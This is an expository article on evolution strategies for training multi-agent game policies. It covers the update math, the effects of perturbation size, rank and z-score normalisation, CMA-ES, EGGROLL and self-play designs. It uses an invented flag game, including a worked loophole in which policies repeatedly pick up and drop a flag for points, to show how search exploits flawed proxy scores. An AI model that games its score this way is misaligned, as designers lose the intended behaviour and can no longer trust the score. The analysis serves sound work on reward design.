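# Evolution strategies for multi-agent game policies, and how they exploit flawed scores

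## Game policies, score-based search and proxy scores

An evolution strategy (ES) is a method of improving a long list of numbers by trial and error. It changes the numbers at random, measures how well each changed version does, and moves the list towards the versions that did well. When the numbers are the settings of a neural network that plays a game, the measurement is the game score, and the search favours networks that score highly. Engineers have used the method for about sixty years, first on physical objects and later on neural networks. The search uses no information about the game except the score, so if the score rewards something other than good play, the search moves towards that instead. Games with several players are harder because each player's score also depends on what the others do.

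### A small game of flags

An invented game can illustrate most of the terms. Two teams, Red and Blue, have two players each and share a square grid with ten flags on it. On each turn, a player can move one square, pick up a flag, or put one down, perhaps for a teammate who is nearer their base. A team captures a flag when one of its players carries it to the team's base. The match ends after 200 turns, and the team with more captured flags wins.

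Each player is an agent, which observes the game and acts in it. A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Here the observation might be the positions of nearby flags and players, and the action is one of the moves just listed. The policy is usually a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine how it responds to each observation. One complete match is an episode. The points an agent receives are its rewards, and their total over the episode is its return.

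A multi-agent game is one in which more than one agent acts. The flag game would be purely competitive with one player on each side, since one player's win is the other's loss. It would be cooperative if there were no Blue team and the task were to gather all ten flags as fast as possible, since the Red players would share a single result. The full version mixes the two. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) studied a real game of this mixed kind, the Capture the Flag mode of the video game Quake III Arena, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team with more captures wins.

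### Perturb, play, score, combine

An ES starts from one parameter vector, which lists the network's parameters in a fixed order, and then repeats three steps. First, it makes a batch of variants by adding a small random amount to each parameter. The standard deviation of this noise is the perturbation size, or sigma. Next, each variant plays one or more episodes, and the scoring program gives it a single number, its fitness, such as the number of flags that Red captured. Last, the search computes a new vector as a weighted sum of the variants, with more weight on those with higher fitness.

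Suppose 100 variants of a Red policy each play the same Blue team. Most capture four flags, but a few happen to turn towards the nearest flag slightly sooner and capture five. The new vector then shifts a little in the direction of the noise added to those few. One shift barely changes the play, but several hundred can turn a clumsy policy into a competent one. The search needs only each variant's noise and score, so it works without any description of flags or turning.

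OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) described this search as "guess and check". For a typical policy network, a million parameters go in and one score comes out. The search assumes only that it can run the evaluation again with other parameters. An ES is called a black-box optimiser because it treats the network, the game, the other players and the scoring rules as a single unknown function.

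The search needs no derivatives, so the score can be noisy or change abruptly, and the work divides easily among many machines. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, ran the search on up to 1,440 parallel workers. Each worker had the others' random seeds and could reconstruct their noise, so the workers only had to exchange one number per episode.

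Gradient-based reinforcement learning, the more common way to train a game policy, uses much more of what happens in an episode than an ES does. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one at every step, and the learning program records the situation, the action and the reward. The program then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter affects a network's output, to make actions that led to reward more likely in those situations and actions that led to penalties less likely. It therefore tries out individual actions, whereas an ES tries out whole sets of parameters. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* that policy-gradient methods add noise at every step, while an ES adds it once, at the start of the episode. Both approaches aim for a high expected reward, so both depend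 on how the reward is designed.

The benefit of the extra detail varies from game to game. In the simple game Flappy Bird, Martínez and colleagues found that an ES reached a stable policy quickly, although deep Q-learning, a gradient-based method, ended with higher rewards. In Breakout, played from the screen image, deep Q-learning averaged about 30 points and the ES stalled near 1.5. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the gradient-based method PPO learned about 20 times faster than the ES, but on two other movement tasks PPO failed to stabilize and the ES gave steadier results. An ES could probably score higher in Breakout, since Salimans and colleagues had reported competitive results on most Atari games with far more computing power and a modified network. Without the modification, random noise in some games tended to produce policies that took the same action whatever was on the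 screen, so the search had few differences in behavior to compare.

### From wind tunnels to language models

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in the 1960s, as students in Berlin, through experiments on physical objects. One early problem was the shape of a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. Classical optimisation methods coped badly with the noisy measurements, so the two, working without a computer, made small random changes to all the settings at once and kept those that helped. According to *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011), the strategies that grew out of this work in the 1960s and 1970s evaluated candidates in generations. The best survived, the rest were discarded, and slightly altered copies of the survivors made up the next generation.

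In natural evolution strategies, which they had been developing since 2008, Wierstra and colleagues replaced surviving individuals with a search distribution that is carried from one generation to the next. It describes a range of possible candidates, with a centre and a spread. The method uses the fitness of sampled candidates to move the distribution towards higher expected fitness. The loop in the flag game is a simplified version in which the current parameter vector is the centre and sigma sets the spread.

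In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived evolution strategies (ES) for neural networks by keeping the spread of the random parameter changes constant and using more machines. With 1,440 processor cores, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. OpenAI said a typical gradient-based set-up on 32 cores would take about ten hours. On Atari games, one hour of ES training beat the published one-day results of A3C, a gradient-based method, on 23 games and fell short on 28. ES needed three to ten times as much game data to match A3C on most of the games, but each piece of data took less computation to process.

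For some years after that, researchers applied ES to networks of a few million parameters at most, because they assumed random search would fail in a much larger space. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to adjust every parameter of language models with up to eight billion parameters. With only 30 variants per round, they achieved higher accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle than the gradient-based methods they compared. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, then introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces the memory needed to store the noise and the computation needed to apply it. They used it to train a model of 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and, separately, a small language model with more than a million variants per round. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since made EGGROLL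 more efficient on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The results for multi-agent games are more modest. Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL on three cooperative games, using policy networks with three layers of 64 units. It trained up to 2.4 times faster than the 2017 form of ES and played about as well. The billion-parameter results come from single models answering questions, so they show that the search can handle very large networks but provide little evidence about how it behaves when several agents play.

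### Proxy scores and a loophole

The intended objective is what the designers want from the policy. In the flag game, they want a Red team that wins, including against opponents it has never met. A scoring program can count only what it can measure, which may differ from this objective. If the designers score something more convenient instead, that measure is a proxy score.

Designers have good reasons to use proxy scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses several of them using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. The real goal is a clean office, but the robot's camera shows only part of the office, so the designers might reward the robot for seeing no mess. It can also earn that reward by disabling its camera. A careful human inspection would be a better measure, but it is impractical for every training example. Some goals are also hard to write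 as a formula.

In games, success usually comes too rarely to learn from easily. A Capture the Flag match involves thousands of actions but yields a single win or loss at the end. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their baseline agent learned nothing from that signal alone. They therefore used the game's own points, which players receive for events such as capturing a flag, and let each agent in a population develop its own weighting of those points. A second, slower process replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, so weightings that led to wins spread. The policies therefore learned from a proxy score that was selected according to whether it led to wins.

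An ES handles delayed reward well because it uses only the total, but it does badly when no reward ever arrives. Suppose fitness is one for a win and zero for a loss, and all 100 variants of a beginner Red policy lose. Their scores are then identical, so the search has no basis for favoring one direction over another. Counting captured flags would help if beginners sometimes capture one. If they rarely do, the designers may also award one point each time a Red player picks up a flag. This looks harmless because a team must pick up a flag before it can carry it home.

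But the rules also let a player put a flag down, so a Red player can repeatedly pick up and drop the same flag, earning a point every second turn. If both Red players reach a flag within ten turns and do this for the rest of the match, Red collects about 190 points. A team that carried all ten flags straight home would collect ten. Meanwhile, Blue is free to capture the other eight flags, and wins. The pick-up rule is a loophole, a flaw that lets a policy score highly without meeting the intended objective, and repeatedly picking up and dropping a flag is an exploit of that loophole.

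An ES can reach this behaviour by the same small steps that lead to good play. Random noise makes one variant drop a flag on the way home and pick it up again. That variant scores one point more than its neighbours, so the next parameter vector shifts slightly towards it. Variants of the new vector drop flags a little more often, and some of them score higher still. As Wahi (2026) points out about optimisation in general in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an optimiser can favour a scorer's defect just by selecting for high scores, without understanding the defect.

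A proxy score can still rank the candidates for a task correctly, as Wahi notes. Wahi treats a score as a compression of a richer goal, much as a set of tests checks only some of a program's requirements. The pick-up count probably ranks teams of ordinary beginners correctly, because teams that pick up more flags tend to win more. The relation fails once a search optimizes hard for the count and finds teams unlike any the designers had in mind. Amodei and colleagues list this among the sources of the problem as Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

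### The parts of a scorer

Fixing the pick-up rule would close one loophole, but the reward rules are only one part of the scorer, which includes everything that determines fitness.

| Part of the scorer | What it does in the flag game | A flaw it could have |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rules | Decide which events earn points | Picking up the same flag again earns another point |
| Game engine | Moves the players and tracks the flags | A flag put down on the edge of a base counts twice |
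| Opponents and partners | Supply the play that Red meets or relies on | Blue stops moving when both Red players stay at home |
| Match program | Sets up matches, adds up results and reports the fitness | A match that crashes goes down as a Red win |

The search receives only the combined result, which does not separate points by source. Five captures might reflect skilful play, a weak Blue team or an error in the flag counter. Amodei and colleagues similarly observe that, for the agent, a bug is just part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other. They note that learning agents had already won video games by using glitches.

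The match program can go wrong, though it is the easiest part to overlook because it seems to stand outside the game. Even the score of a board game "must be computed somewhere", as Amodei and colleagues put it. A recent example involves AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an evolutionary process keeps those that score well. One mathematician interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reported that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve is not an evolution strategy in the sense used here, and because its candidates are pieces of code, they can affect the scoring program unusually directly, whereas a game policy can do so only through its moves. Moves may sometimes be enough. Amodei and colleagues cite work showing that an agent could, in principle, run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario.

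## How score differences become changes to a policy

An ES receives only one number per variant from the scorer and combines a batch of these numbers into a single change to the parameters. The rule for this comes from a short calculation, which also shows how strongly a loophole in the score moves the parameters toward it, and from how far away.

### The smoothed score and its gradient

Write θ for the current parameter vector and F(θ) for the fitness of the policy with those parameters. A variant has the parameters θ + σε, where σ is the perturbation size and ε is a vector of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search does not climb F itself. It climbs the smoothed score, which is the average fitness of all the variants that the noise could produce:

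J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here E is the average over ε. To increase J, the search needs the gradient of J, a vector that lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases. Nobody can differentiate F directly, because it contains a game engine and other players. Martínez and colleagues describe the standard four-step workaround.

1. Call the variant's parameters x, and let p(x) be the normal density centred on θ with standard deviation σ. Then J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx, and θ appears only in the density.
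2. Differentiate with respect to θ. Only the density changes, so ∇J(θ) = ∫ F(x) ∇p(x) dx.
3. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the integral becomes an average again: ∇J(θ) = E[F(x) ∇log p(x)].
4. For a normal density, log p(x) is −‖x − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ.

The result is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The program multiplies the noise vector of each of the n variants by that variant's score, adds up the products and divides by nσ to get a gradient estimate g. The new parameter vector is θ + αg, where α is the learning rate. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Lorenc and Neruda, 2025) notes that OpenAI's published code leaves out the division by σ. Without that division, changing σ also changes the effective learning rate, so the same settings can behave differently in code that includes it.

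### Crashes, jumps and late rewards

The derivation differentiates only the normal density, which is smooth everywhere, so F can be discontinuous. Suppose a policy with one parameter scores one point for a win, and it wins when the parameter is above 0.1 and loses when it is below. At θ = 0, a tiny change in the parameter doesn't change the result, so F has a slope of zero. With σ = 0.1, however, about 16% of variants win, and J has a slope of about 2.4 because increasing θ slightly puts more variants above 0.1. Sarkar and colleagues give the general condition that J has a gradient even where F is discontinuous, as long as F has a well-defined average over the noise.

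Evolution strategies can handle policies that choose among a few separate moves, where a small change in a parameter either flips the choice or does nothing. They can also handle matches that crash, as long as the match program reports a score for them. If that score is high, the search will favour parameters that cause crashes.

Late rewards cause no difficulty for an ES either, because F is the total reward for the whole episode. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, since each step adds its own noise. An ES avoids that growth. Policy-gradient methods can reduce the variance by discounting later rewards, but this biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects. However, an ES needs complete episodes, so one slow match can delay a whole round. Salimans and colleagues therefore capped the length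 of episodes and adjusted the cap during training.

### Mirrored pairs, ranks and z-scores

The estimate g is correct on average but noisy when there are few variants. Suppose every Red team receives 10 points for taking part. The bonus gives no information about which direction is better, and its effect cancels over many variants because the noise vectors average to zero. In a batch of 20, their average is only close to zero, so with one parameter and σ = 0.1, the bonus alone typically shifts the estimated slope by about 22, up or down at random.

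Mirrored sampling removes this error. The program tests each noise vector twice, once added to θ and once subtracted, and each pair contributes

(F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)) ε / 2σ

The bonus appears in both scores and drops out.

A few very high scores can also dominate the sum, so Salimans and colleagues replaced scores with ranks. They found that this reduced the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy. In a common version, the worst variant receives −0.5, the best receives 0.5, and the others are evenly spaced in between. A score of 100 and a score of a million then count the same if each comes first in its batch. Because the update depends only on the order of the scores, it no longer follows the gradient of J exactly.

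Qiu and colleagues used z-scores instead in their work on language models. A z-score is a variant's score minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Z-scores can exaggerate small differences in very small batches. With two variants, they are always +1 and −1, so an accidental difference moves the parameters as far as a real one. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that this normalisation could make training with two variants fail when answers were scored only as right or wrong. Without it, two variants were enough to improve a model on school mathematics problems and on sorting questions by type.

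### A narrow loophole in one dimension

A hypothetical policy with one parameter, θ, illustrates how these choices affect an exploit. θ starts at 0, and the score from honest play rises with θ at a slope of 1. A loophole between θ = 0.095 and θ = 0.105 is worth 100 points. With σ = 0.1, the loophole is centered one σ from the starting point and is a tenth of a σ wide.

The standard normal density at a distance of one standard deviation is 0.242, so about 0.1 × 0.242, or 2.4%, of variants land in the loophole. They add about 2.4 points to the smoothed score. Each has ε close to 1, so its term in the gradient formula is about 100 × 1 / 0.1 = 1,000. Since they make up 2.4% of variants, they add about 24 to the slope of J, bringing it to about 25, although the slope of F at that point is only 1. If the steps are small, the search moves right until θ is about 0.1025, inside the loophole, and stays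 there. The policy now scores 100, although only about 4% of its variants do.

The effect of σ does not simply increase or decrease as σ grows. The table lists the figures for a policy still at θ = 0.

| Perturbation size | Variants in the loophole | Added to smoothed score | Added to slope | Chance that 20 variants all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.4 | 24 | 61% |
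| 0.05 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 43 | 80% |
| 0.02 | about 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.02 | almost 100% |

When σ is 0.5, the noise is so wide that the loophole hardly affects the slope, and the search passes over it. At 0.05, fewer variants hit the loophole than at 0.1, but it has a stronger effect on the slope. At 0.02, the loophole is five σ away, so the search follows the score from honest play, which in this example leads towards the loophole. Once θ reaches 0.06, the loophole adds about 270 to the slope. If the loophole were on the left, at −0.1, the same search would move away from it and never find it.

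These figures are averages over an unlimited number of variants, but a real batch may contain no hits. With 20 variants and σ = 0.1, there is a 61% chance that all of them miss, which leaves the estimated slope near 1. A single hit adds 100 × 1 / (20 × 0.1) = 50. The average of 24 therefore combines rounds with no pull toward the loophole and rounds with a pull of 50 or more. A miss usually only delays the discovery, since the chance of missing in ten straight rounds from the same starting point is below 1%. The learning rate α determines how far a hit moves the policy. If α is 0.001, one hit moves it 0.05 to the right, halfway to the loophole. If α is 0.01, the same hit moves it 0.5, far beyond the loophole, where the pull is negligible.

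Variants in the loophole supply about 96% of the average update under raw scores, but only about 4% under ranks. A ranked search with σ = 0.1 passes through the loophole and continues with honest play. The loophole still affects the ranked search slightly, which is easier to measure with the loophole on the left, so that honest play and the exploit lie in opposite directions. Raw scores then give a slope of about −23, and the search moves left into the loophole. A ranked search still moves right, but its average step is about 9% shorter than it would be without the loophole. In a batch of 20, one variant in the loophole shortens the step by about a fifth. The ranked figures would be the same even if the loophole were worth a million points.

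Ranks give less protection against a loophole that is wide compared with σ. With σ = 0.1, the loophole would have to be about 0.12 wide to stop a ranked search. With σ = 0.005, the original width of 0.01 is enough, and a search that reaches the loophole stays there. Ranks also fail when all the variants outside the loophole tie, such as when they all lose. Only the variants inside it then score differently, so they determine the whole direction of the update.

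Z-scores limit an outlier's effect on the length of the update step better than its effect on the direction. If one variant in a batch of 20 exploits a flaw in the score, it receives a z-score of about 4.4 and every other variant receives about −0.2. The differences in real performance among those 19 almost vanish, so the update comes mainly from the variant that exploited the flaw.

A real network has thousands or millions of parameters, and the share of variants that land in a loophole depends on how far the loophole extends in all those dimensions at once. The example shows how the parts of the calculation interact, but it cannot predict how often a real search finds a loophole.

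### Keeping the best and reshaping the noise

The older, canonical form of the method, the (μ, λ) evolution strategy, changes the policy without estimating a gradient. The program makes λ variants, keeps the μ highest-scoring ones and takes their weighted average as the new parameter vector. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested this on eight Atari games, including the Q*bert runs that became a standard example of an exploit. They used 798 variants and kept 50, weighting the variant in place i in proportion to log(50.5) − log(i). The best variant had 8.2% of the total weight, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%.

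This simple version, without mirrored pairs, performed about as well as the 2017 form of ES. After five hours of training, it did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons between runs and significantly worse in 7. Playing these games evidently doesn't require an accurate gradient estimate.

The steep weights make the canonical form more sensitive to a loophole than evenly spaced ranks are. In the example with the loophole on the left and σ = 0.1, about 19 of 798 variants would land in the loophole, take the first 19 places and receive about 74% of the weight. This would reduce the policy's average move to the right from about 0.23 to close to zero.

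All the methods so far add noise of the same size in every direction, although a network may be far more sensitive to some parameters than to others. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns the shape of the noise. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains the procedure. The program draws variants from a normal distribution with a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which determines in which directions the noise is wide or narrow. It moves m to the weighted average of the best variants, as in the canonical form. For each selected variant, it then calculates the step y = (x − m)/σ from the old mean and updates the matrix:

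C ← (1 − c) C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

The constant c controls how fast C changes, and the weights wᵢ favour the best variants. The next batch is then more likely to repeat steps that succeeded. The steps are measured from the old mean because the selected variants would look tightly clustered if measured from the new one. The noise would then shrink in the direction of progress, and the search could stop too early.

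The product yyᵀ is the same for a step and its opposite, so this update has the same effect whether the search is making steady progress or moving back and forth. CMA-ES therefore also keeps an evolution path, a running sum of recent moves of the mean in which consistent moves add up and opposite moves cancel. A further update of C uses this path to stretch the noise along directions in which the search keeps moving. If several steps in a row lead towards a loophole, the noise will stretch that way just as it would towards better play. A separate rule adjusts σ.

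The matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, which limits the method to small and medium-sized problems. For the 1.7-million-parameter Atari network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the matrix would have almost three trillion entries. They tried the standard rule for adapting σ alone, but σ barely changed over the few thousand updates they could run, so they left it fixed.

### More than a finite difference

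A finite-difference method estimates a slope by changing a parameter slightly and dividing the change in score by the change in the parameter. OpenAI described its ES as finite differences along 100 random directions. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argued that this description misses an important difference. Finite differences use tiny changes to find the slope at one point, whereas an ES improves the average score of a cloud of policies. Because σ stays fixed, the ES favours regions where a policy keeps its score when its parameters are perturbed.

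"ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator" first compares ES with finite differences on artificial landscapes with two parameters. One is a ring of high fitness around a hole where fitness is zero. With σ = 0.16, the ES placed its centre in the hole, because most of its variants then landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as finite differences did. Another landscape has a rising path that steadily narrows. With σ = 0.12, the ES stopped partway, while finite differences followed the path to its end.

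A third landscape has a gap of zero fitness with higher fitness beyond it. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap because some variants landed on the far side. In the same way, variants in the example reach the loophole before the policy does. Finite differences crossed the gap only with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its previous direction. With momentum, they also moved into the gap when there was no higher fitness beyond it, whereas the ES stayed where it was.

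Lehman and colleagues then tested policies that could already make a simulated humanoid walk, with scores of about 6,000. Some had been trained with an ES, some with a genetic algorithm, and some with TRPO, a gradient-based method. The researchers took ten policies from each method and made 1,000 copies of each policy, adding noise with σ = 0.02 to the parameters. The ES policies kept significantly more of their scores. This is good evidence that they are robust to parameter changes, and it is one basis for the claim that smoothing protects against exploits. Lehman and colleagues left open whether such policies also cope better with new opponents. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that in some games even their best ES policies did badly from different starting positions, so robustness to parameter changes does not guarantee robustness to changes in the game.

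*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that subtracting the current policy's score from each variant's score turns the ES estimate into a finite difference. The effect of this subtraction, like that of the turning-up bonus, shrinks to zero as the number of variants grows. The proof seems to contradict Lehman and colleagues, but it uses differences over the same distance as the ES noise, whereas they compared large perturbations with tiny ones. Their companion paper, *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), likewise describes an ES as optimising a population and not just a point.

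The better description depends on σ and the size of the network. A noise vector for d parameters has length about σ√d, so the same σ moves a large network further than a small one. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the ES gradient approaches the ordinary gradient at θ, under mild conditions on F. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, some effects of the landscape's shape remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even on some smooth landscapes.

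### Better policies from worse variants

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues called it crucial that random perturbations occasionally produce a variant with a better return. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that this is unnecessary. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles and on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Each round used 30 variants with σ = 0.001, and every variant attempted the same 800 problems. Early in training, many variants beat the current model (the "parent"). Later, the share that did fell to zero or nearly zero and stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with an image classifier of only 60,000 parameters.

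Z-scores compare variants with each other and not with the parent, so a variant's noise vector can receive a positive weight even if the variant is worse than the parent. For example, if the parent solves 80% of the problems and its variants solve between 60% and 66%, the noise vector of a variant at 66% receives a positive weight because that variant scored above the variants' average.

The comparison is informative because random noise vectors in billions of dimensions all have almost the same length. Every variant therefore moves about the same distance from the parent and loses a similar amount of performance, so the remaining differences in score come from the directions of the moves. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at short distances also tended to do so at long ones, even where every variant was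 worse than the parent.

Combining the variants improves the ratio of useful to useless change. Each noise vector has a small component along the gradient and a very large one in irrelevant directions. In a simplified model, the weighted average preserves the expected useful component and shrinks the irrelevant one by a factor of the square root of the number of variants. With 30 variants and seven billion parameters, the irrelevant component is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful one. The method works because these irrelevant changes have little effect on the language model's performance. Dailey and colleagues saw little further gain per step beyond about 30 variants.

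They also tried simply moving a short way towards the best of the 30 variants. The model improved, but less than with the full update. Reducing σ to between 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced variants that beat the parent, but training went more slowly. At such short distances, small irregularities in the measured score hid the differences between directions. If s is the size of those irregularities and Q is a matrix that describes the curvature of the score around the parent, the best perturbation size in their model is

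σ = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

where tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Noisier scores call for larger perturbations and sharper curvature calls for smaller ones.

Cognizant AI Lab's *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) concludes that methods which keep only elite variants may throw away useful information. Dailey and colleagues show that a parent can beat all its variants during ordinary, successful training. This makes exploits harder to recognise, because a policy that scores far more than most of its variants, as the policy in the loophole does in the one-dimensional example, is not necessarily exploiting a flaw. They measured the effect on single models with fixed sets of problems, and it was weaker with smaller batches, which give noisier scores. It may therefore be weaker in games with random starts and changing opponents.

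### A million variants per round

EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, makes large batches practical by simplifying the noise. Most of a neural network's parameters are in matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary noise needs about 16.8 million random numbers per variant. EGGROLL instead draws two thin matrices, A and B, with r columns each, and uses ABᵀ/√r as the noise. With r = 1, this takes only 8,192 random numbers. A graphics processor can also use the same unperturbed matrix for all the variants and add a correction for each one that takes little computation. For billion-parameter models trained with large batches, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise.

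Each variant can now change the matrix only in a very restricted way, but the sum of many variants' changes is not restricted in this way. Kaya and Hashemi calculated how much the restriction still increases the variance of the estimate when the score is roughly linear near the current parameters. At a width of 4,096, noise with r = 1 adds only 0.098%. They also replaced the mirrored pair with a single evaluation per direction. With equal training time, this version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

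In the loophole example with σ = 0.02, a batch of 20 variants drawn around θ = 0 would almost never include one that hits the loophole. A batch of 1,048,576, the largest that Sarkar and colleagues used, would have about a 63% chance of at least one hit. Under raw scores, a single hit would add more than 1,000 to the estimated slope in the batch of 20, but only about 0.02 in the large batch, which is too little to matter compared with the contribution from honest play.

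## What an evolution strategy measures when several agents play

The update rule treats fitness as a function of one parameter vector, F(θ). In a game with several agents, fitness also depends on the policies of all the other players, o, so it is F(θ, o). For example, a Red policy that captures five flags against a slow Blue team may capture only one against a fast team. Klijn and Eiben (2021), in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call an agent's measured performance subjective for this reason.

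An ES needs one number for each variant, so its designers must decide whom the variant plays with and against, and how to combine the results. Each choice gives the search a different objective, even if the rules of the game and the network stay the same. The table lists the main designs for a round with n variants, where o₁ to oₘ are fixed opponents with weights wⱼ, and θₜ is the parent in round t. In the last two rows, each of P players has its own parameters, uₚ is the score of player p, and θ₋ₚ is the other players' parameters. The game counts are for one game per pairing.

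| Design | Fitness of a variant | Matches per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponents | Σⱼ wⱼ F(θₜ + σε, oⱼ) | nm |
| Self-play against the current parent | F(θₜ + σε, θₜ) | n |
| Average over the last k parents | (1/k) Σₛ F(θₜ + σε, θₜ₋ₛ), for s = 0 to k − 1 | nk |
| One shared team score | The team's total when every member uses θₜ + σε | n |
| Perturbing one player at a time | uₚ(θₚ + σεₚ, θ₋ₚ) | nP |
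| Perturbing all players at once | uₚ(θ₁ + σε₁, θ₂ + σε₂, …) for every player p | n |

### Fixed opponents

Fixed opponents turn the game back into a single-agent problem, because the other players become part of an unchanging environment. Scores from different rounds are comparable, and a rising curve means the policy is improving against those particular opponents. But progress can stop early if fitness counts wins. Once the policy beats the whole pool, nearly all the variants tie, and the search gets as little information from their scores as when they all lose.

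In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in a maritime capture-the-flag competition with three agents on each side. Their method, FAMOU, uses evolutionary search over code, not an ES. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, so there is no parameter vector, Gaussian noise or gradient estimate. The programs here are Python files of 500 to 1,700 lines. FAMOU still scores each program's fitness from weighted results against a pool of opponents, as in the first row of the table.

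FAMOU changes the pool as the programs improve. Each new champion joins the pool, so later programs must beat earlier champions as well as the original opponents. FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent the champion does worst against and shrinks the other weights to keep the total at 1. With five opponents weighted 0.2 each, the hardest opponent's weight would rise to 0.4 and the others would fall to 0.15.

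Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems that kept their opponents fixed. They tested the systems against five opponents from the training pool and five that none of the systems had trained against. With the same language model, the fixed-pool system ShinkaEvolve won 78% of its games against the training opponents and FAMOU won 74%, so a test on those opponents alone would have ranked ShinkaEvolve higher. Against the new opponents, ShinkaEvolve won only 34% of its games, while FAMOU won 62%.

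These figures average three runs per system, but the systems differ in more than their pools. When Li and colleagues removed only the growing pool from FAMOU, its combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 in a single run, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.084). FAMOU also ranks programs on three games per opponent and then checks the leaders on 20, because in early tests the three-game scores had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games. Removing the 20-game check lowered the combined score more, to 0.385.

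Noisy scores are probably a smaller problem for an ES than for FAMOU. FAMOU has to select individual programs, so one that scored well by luck can become champion, whereas an ES combines results from the whole batch, and much of the noise averages out. An ES can also face new opponents between rounds quite easily, since each update compares only variants from the same round.

### Past parents as opponents

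Self-play needs no hand-written opponents. In its simplest form, every variant plays the current parent, so the opponent improves along with the policy. Klijn and Eiben's coevolutionary ES extends this to the last k parents. The noise and the update are those of an ordinary ES, and only the scoring changes:

1. Each variant plays the current parent and the k − 1 parents before it. Each pair plays twice and swaps sides in between, since one side often has an advantage, such as serving first in Pong.
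2. The variant's average result is its fitness.

The formula Klijn and Eiben print sums over k + 1 parents but divides by k, which changes only the size of the step. They give three reasons for the design. Several opponents produce a more reliable score than one, older parents help the policy keep skills it might otherwise lose, and all variants play against the same parents, so their scores are directly comparable.

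Suppose both teams in the flag game use this method, with one parameter that sets how far the players roam from their base. The current parent has θ = 0.50, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.004. A variant's score against each parent is its average winning margin in flags over the two games.

| Noise ε | Margin against current parent | Margin against previous parent | Fitness | Fitness × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
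| 1.0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.4. Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives an estimated slope of 3.5, so the step is 0.004 × 3.5 = 0.014 and the new parent has θ = 0.514. The round takes 16 games. Playing against only the current parent would take eight, but the sum would be 5.6 and the step 0.056, four times as long. The first variant does well mainly because the current parent has a weakness that the previous parent lacks, and averaging over both parents reduces the effect of that weakness on the update.

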